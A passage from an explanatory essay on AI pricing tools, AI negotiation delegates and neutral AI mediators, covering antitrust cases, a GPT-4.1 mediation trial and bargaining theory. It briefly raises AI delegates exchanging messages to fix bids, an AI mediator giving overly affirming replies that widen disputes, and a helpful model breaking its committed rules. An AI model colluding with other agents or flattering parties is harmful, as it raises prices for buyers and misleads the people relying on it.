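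The case against RealPage raised similar concerns about software that recommended rents to competing landlords. In August 2024, the U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their leases and that it used these data to recommend rents to their rivals. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using rivals' current private data to recommend rents and would allow training on such data only if they were at least a year old. A settlement of this kind needs a court's approval.

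Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiment supports this approach, because prices fell when one delegate couldn't see its rival's past prices. The support is indirect because they withheld prices, which are public in many markets, while the RealPage case concerned private lease data pooled by one company.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the guests hadn't plausibly alleged that the hotels agreed to follow the software's recommendations, or that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025 on a narrower point, ruling that the hotels' separate licenses for the same software didn't themselves restrain trade.

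Some states have since passed laws about shared pricing tools. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. It forbids using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the tool's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out that the rivals acted independently. New York's 2025 law covers only software that coordinates rents between landlords.

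If the two snow-clearing suppliers had each asked ChatGPT what to bid, that would be weaker evidence of an agreement than the facts alleged against RealPage. Their conversations are separate, so one supplier's costs normally don't reach the other's advisor. Nobody invited them to join a plan, and nobody checks whether they follow the recommendations. So many people use ChatGPT that each supplier has an obvious innocent reason for choosing it.

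Suppliers' use of the same chatbot could weaken a collusion case against them. Investigators have long treated identical bids as a warning sign, but the suppliers could now reply that the model gave them both the same answer. An investigator could test that explanation by repeatedly asking the model each supplier's question.

However, a chatbot creates a written record. If one supplier typed, "Our rival uses ChatGPT too, so we can both keep bidding $100,000," an investigator might be able to obtain the message. It would show what the supplier expected, but it wouldn't prove that the rival had agreed to anything. If the two suppliers had instead agreed to ask ChatGPT and bid whatever it recommended, they would have rigged the tender, even if neither mentioned a price. The law firm Winston & Strawn, which Fish and colleagues quote, warns companies not to adopt pricing software "with the understanding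 that others in the industry are using it" and that it will help stabilize prices.

California's law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that is given only one supplier's costs, because the chatbot uses no data from competitors. The law might cover a chatbot that searches the web for rivals' past bids. Even then, the city would have to show an agreement or coercion.

A supplier also can't count on avoiding liability by blaming its AI. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." If two suppliers' AI delegates exchanged messages and fixed their bids, a court might well treat the deal as the suppliers' own, since companies are often liable for what their human agents do on the job. It is less clear how courts will apply this to software that nobody told to collude.

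Since the law rarely applies to tacit collusion, the city may do better to change the tender by inviting more bidders or holding it less often. Suppose each supplier's δ is 0.75 from one year to the next, enough to sustain high bids in an annual tender. If the city awarded three years of work at once, suppliers would have to wait three years to retaliate against a rival who undercut them. The weight each supplier puts on the next tender would fall to 0.75³, or about 0.42, and undercutting would be more profitable than keeping bids high.

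## A single AI that openly serves both sides

In the van sale, neither side's private advisor knows what the delivery date is worth to the other side. A neutral AI that interviewed both clients in confidence would know, and could propose that the buyer pay $550 more than the agreed price to get the van today.

The neutral AI wouldn't have to repeat what the buyer or seller had said, but the seller could still infer from its proposal that early delivery is worth at least $550 to the buyer. The AI also couldn't tell the seller to hold out for $10,500 without taking her side, so she might still want an advisor of her own.

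### Why people may say more after they have a deal

While the price is still being negotiated, the buyer has good reason to hide that he needs the van by Monday. Telling the seller would benefit them both, but only the buyer would bear the risk.

The Harvard economist Howard Raiffa proposed a way around this in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985). The parties first negotiate a deal as usual. A neutral third party then speaks to each of them separately and proposes a replacement. The first deal stands unless both accept the replacement. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes a simpler form in which the parties just ask each other whether they can improve the agreement.

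Yang and Nyarko explain why the order should matter. Once the van's buyer has a deal at $9,500, the seller can't use the buyer's secret deadline to raise that price, because the buyer can always insist on the existing deal. The deadline has then lost most of its bargaining value, and sharing it can help both of them.

Secrecy still has some value, though. Early delivery creates another $500 of surplus, which the buyer and seller still have to divide. If the buyer tells the seller that early delivery is worth $800 to him, she might ask for $790. A neutral that keeps his figure confidential reduces that risk, but he still has an incentive to say $400. And a supplier who will negotiate with the same buyer next year may prefer to keep its secrets even after signing.

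Yang and Nyarko acknowledge a more pessimistic view, in which the second stage is just another negotiation with better fallback positions. Some earlier studies found that a better fallback doesn't make people more open and may make them less so. In favor of the second stage, they cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang on procurement auctions. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred and could recommend it before or after the auction. When that location was also the cheapest for them, 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterward, but only 42% of bidders did so beforehand, when competition could have taken the savings from them. The experiment had no mediator, but it shows people withholding useful information until competition can no longer lower their price.

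### The trial with GPT-4.1

Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with American adults recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They negotiated by text chat. Yang and Nyarko randomly assigned each pair either to keep its first agreement or to go on to a second stage with the AI.

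In the second stage, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the negotiation transcript but not the confidential role descriptions, so participants decided what to reveal. It then drafted a new agreement from both interviews. Of the 75 pairs that received a proposal, 65 adopted it. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did.

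Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Without the AI | With the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | +0.74 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | +0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | +0.64 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | +0.35 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | +0.04 |

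Only the last difference was small enough to be due to chance. Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI routinely found agreements that left at least one person better off and neither worse off. Since either person could refuse, the 65 acceptances suggest that neither expected to lose. But Yang and Nyarko assigned no dollar value to the added terms, so nobody can calculate how much surplus, if any, those terms created.

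The pay rules also made agreement easier. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement, "including price and other terms". According to the instructions, they weren't competing for the bonus and both could earn it. They therefore had less reason to guard information than people in a real sale, where each dollar the seller gains on the price comes from the buyer. They could also reasonably have thought that a longer list of helpful terms would raise the bonus.

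The proposals rarely changed the price, where the two sides' interests conflict. They kept the agreed price in 73 of 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They mostly added practical details that few pairs had included in their first agreement, such as when the buyer would pay (in 70 proposals) and how the domain would change hands (in 65). These details matter because a vague deal can fail later, but an ordinary contract template for selling a domain would contain many of them. A third group that received a template instead of an interview would have shown how much the confidential conversations contributed.

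The interviews also covered topics that few participants cared about. The most common was public recognition or promotion, which came up in 109 of 152 interviews. Of the 105 people whose view was clear enough to classify, 29 wanted it. The AI had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it may have raised the topic itself.

Some of the higher satisfaction may come from the attention people got from the AI. As Yang and Nyarko point out, pairs without the AI had no comparable conversation after their deal, while the others knew in advance that an AI would look for "win-win improvements". The researchers also didn't vary the timing of the interviews, so the trial can't confirm that people were more candid because the price was already settled. The trial is good evidence that strangers will talk to an AI neutral and usually accept what it drafts, but much weaker evidence about the size of the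 gains.

An AI mediator can also be too affirming in a private interview. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates by talking to either a professional mediator or an AI built on GPT-4o. The AI estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the mediators did, but 36.6% of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the mediators'. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on a 5-point scale), while those who had talked to a mediator rated them as less important (−0.36).

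The shift may be partly due to chance because there were so few students, and none of them went on to negotiate. Still, a neutral AI that privately encourages both sides could widen the disagreement it is supposed to settle. New instructions to challenge vague answers reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

### The weaker record of earlier software

Researchers tried to automate Raiffa's idea long before language models. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) describes a program its authors built, called Negotiation Assistant. Users stated how much they valued each possible outcome, and the program could suggest changes to a finished deal that would raise one side's score without lowering the other's.

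Yang and Nyarko recount that 14 pairs whose deal could be improved reached this stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. A larger study used Inspire, a web-based system, and found 163 pairs whose deal could be improved. Of these, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21, or about one in eight of the 163, ended with a better deal.

The programs may have failed partly because people's preferences had changed. In *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel notes that only 20.8% of negotiators in one set of Inspire data were willing to accept improvements calculated from the preferences they had stated before the talks. He suggests that people come to feel entitled to whatever the other side has offered.

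Gimpel tested this with 42 students who negotiated a lease with a landlord simulated by software. Students whose offers had all included an elevator later wanted more than twice as large a rent reduction to give it up as students whose offers had never included one. The effect was even larger for a balcony. The groups had only 7 to 14 students each, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason for a neutral to ask about preferences after the first deal, as GPT-4.1 did.

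Using the older programs also meant bargaining again. Participants in the Negotiation Assistant study said this brought back the unpleasant part of the talks. GPT-4.1 wrote the new agreement itself, so the two sides only had to accept or reject it.

Even so, the 87% adoption rate and the one-in-eight improvement rate measure different things. The older programs could count a deal as improved only if the scores rose, while the domain trial had no scores. Every pair in the trial that reached an initial deal also went on to the second stage automatically. Most Inspire pairs never entered that stage, but 40% of the pairs that entered it improved their deal.

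Negotiation Assistant was much more useful *during* the talks. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs who used it (43%) reached a deal that made good use of trades between issues, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs (12%) who negotiated in person or by email. So a neutral can help before the parties have signed, but it then has to deal with their reasons for hiding information.

### A limit that no neutral can remove

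Those reasons limit what any neutral can achieve. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the other's value leaves room for a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if both are free to misstate their values and to walk away, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both could gain.

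If a neutral asked both sides of the van sale for their reservation prices and split the difference, each side would have a reason to lie. Honest answers of $8,000 from the seller and $11,000 from the buyer would give a price of $9,500, but the buyer could pay $9,000 by claiming a limit of $10,000. That lie still allows a deal because the true limits are $3,000 apart. If the buyer's true limit were $8,500, understating it by $1,000 would put it below the seller's minimum and end the talks.

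To see how much this costs, suppose that each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the two values are independent. Let d be the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's, which is also the surplus from a sale. Small positive gaps are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap d is 1 − d. If everyone knew both values, every sale with a positive gap would go ahead, and the average surplus across all pairs, including those that shouldn't trade, would be

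∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

When values are private, the procedure has to make honesty worthwhile. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 could act like one who values it at 0.7, so telling the truth must bring him at least as much as pretending would. The same applies to a seller, who could pretend to value the item more highly than she does. In this example, a sale creates a total gain of d, the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's, while the gains needed to keep both sides honest average 1 − d per sale. The sales therefore create enough only if the average gap among completed sales is at least 1/2.

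If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average gap would be only 1/3. Some sales therefore have to fail, and the least costly ones to lose are those with the smallest gaps. If a sale happens only when the gap is at least t, the average gap among sales is (1 + 2t)/3. This reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4, and the average surplus is then

∫ d(1 − d) dd, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

| Procedure | Smallest gap that leads to a sale | Share of all pairs that trade | Average surplus |
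|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows both values | 0 | 50% | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Best procedure with private values | 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 (0.141) |
| Broker that maximizes its own profit | 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 (0.083) |

The best procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the surplus, because the lost sales are worth little. An outsider could save every worthwhile sale by subsidizing the parties, but the subsidy would have to average 1/6, as much as the entire surplus.

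The buyer and seller can reach the limit without AI. Each writes down a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If both choose their best prices given how the other will choose, the result matches that of the best procedure. For example, if values range from $0 to $10,000, a seller who values an item at $4,000 would ask for $5,167, and a buyer who values it at $6,000 would offer $4,833. They wouldn't trade, even though a sale would have created $2,000 in value.

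A more capable neutral AI can't do better, because the theorem covers every set of rules, including any number of rounds and any line of questioning. A buyer with a limit of $6,000 can answer any question as a buyer with a limit of $5,000 would. Greater intelligence helps the AI find good terms from the answers it gets, but doesn't ensure that the answers are true.

The neutral must also be able to commit to the rules even after learning both values, as Ohio State University's lecture notes on the theorem point out. Having heard $4,000 and $6,000, it would have to let the sale fail. A model trained to be helpful might well suggest $5,000 instead. That would save this sale, but once people expected the neutral to do this, they would have more reason to misstate their values in the next one.

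The limit depends on its assumptions, including that the parties can't prove their values. The van's seller could show the neutral her written offer from the dealer, which would leave her less room to exaggerate. An AI might also infer a buyer's limit from how he shops, as a model did with the delegates that Alavi and Nozari studied. But buyers who knew this would have a reason to disguise their habits or avoid the service.

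Efficient trade also depends on who owns the item at the start. The lecture notes give an example in which each party owns half of the item, and the one who names the higher value buys the other out for a third of that figure. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the item always goes to the party who values it more, and neither party expects to lose. Since neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling, the temptation to exaggerate balances the temptation to understate. A divorcing couple who own a house together may therefore be easier to help than two strangers negotiating over a van. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible under different assumptions about how people value money and the item.

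Where the limit applies, a neutral can still help the parties get much closer to it. Larsen's *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* analyzed about 265,000 negotiations over wholesale used cars, and the results fell short even of what the theorem allows, according to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*. In the same market, *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, found that high-performing human mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones, because they helped the parties agree faster rather than pushing those who disagreed to keep negotiating.

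The theorem still applies to Raiffa's procedure, since the van's buyer can understate what early delivery is worth to him. But only the improvement is at risk. If he understates too much, he and the seller lose the $500 from earlier delivery but keep the $3,000 from the sale. If the parties to a lawsuit haven't agreed on anything when they turn to a neutral, they have no earlier deal to fall back on. Even if the settlement condition holds, each side can overstate its chances, and the case may go to trial.

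### Mediating the choice of agents

A neutral mediator could also step in before the talks begin, when clients choose and instruct their AIs. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend mediation at this stage to avoid the bad equilibria they warn of. In one of their examples, two parties bargain over a contract through AI delegates. Each party picks either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves the deal a little but mainly shifts bargaining power to the second party.

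| Choices | First party's payoff | Second party's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool (the equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both cheap, after a platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both strong, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

The ban raises the total by about 9%, but the second party loses slightly. Both would prefer strong models without the tool to the original equilibrium, yet banning the tool doesn't produce that outcome because each still saves money by switching to a cheap model. The payoffs are invented, so the example shows that such a problem can exist rather than how common it is.

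Madmon and Tennenholtz describe three gentler methods. A mediator can pay clients to make certain choices or charge them for others, recommend choices to both sides, or decide what information to give them. Suppose two delegates must use the same message format, and each client prefers a different one. If the formats match, the client who prefers that format gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend one format to both. Neither client gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each averages 4. Whether the number on the van's advertisement is odd or even could serve the same purpose as the coin toss.

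They also consider the objection that markets may correct themselves and that intervention can discourage useful tools. They reply that mediation isn't always needed, and that researchers should work out when it is. On fairness, they suggest that a mediator could be required to leave every party at least as well off, a test the contract ban would fail.

Someone also needs the authority to mediate. A procurement platform can set rules for the software it admits, but nobody has that authority over two strangers with their own chatbots. The benefits depend on who counts as a party. If a platform recommended bids to rival suppliers to raise their combined profit, the buyer would pay more.

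### Can a company be loyal to both sides?

A neutral AI that hears both sides' secrets has to be trustworthy, and a commercial one also has to make money. Yang and Nyarko call their AI an *information fiduciary*. The law professor Jack Balkin used this term for companies that hold people's sensitive information and should owe them duties of care and loyalty, somewhat as doctors and lawyers do.

Yang and Nyarko summarize the dispute over his proposal. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a for-profit platform can't be loyal to its users if it also owes duties to its shareholders. They worry that the label would do little but delay stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that the law often applies fiduciary duties to those who serve several principals, and that the objection confuses a company's duties with those of its managers. Managers may owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders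 while the company owes loyalty to its customers.

Tuch's reply makes it plausible that the law could impose such duties, but not that a company would find it profitable to obey them. Yang and Nyarko consider the objection weaker in their setting, where the AI served two people in one transaction and didn't make money from their information. That is true of a university experiment, but a company offering the same service would need to charge someone, and how it charged could bias its proposals.

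Myerson and Satterthwaite's profit-maximizing broker shows what could happen if one company controlled access to deals. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the broker would permit a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2. This would halve the available surplus, and the broker would keep half of what remained. Competition would limit this, since the van's buyer and seller can also deal directly. A fee for each accepted proposal, like a marketplace's commission, would reward the provider for pushing changes that people don't need.

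The two clients' interests also conflict. The rules that stop a lawyer from representing opponents don't stop a mediator from serving both, because a mediator doesn't promise to get either of them the best price. An AI neutral could likewise promise to keep both sides' secrets and favor neither, and those promises don't contradict each other. Keeping them may be harder when one side is a frequent customer. A company that brings the provider thousands of contracts a year is worth far more to the provider than a woman selling one van, and she can't see whether the AI's proposals favor the company. A flat fee, split equally and owed whether or not the sides agree, would remove the incentive to push them to accept a proposal, but the provider would still have an incentive to please the frequent customer.
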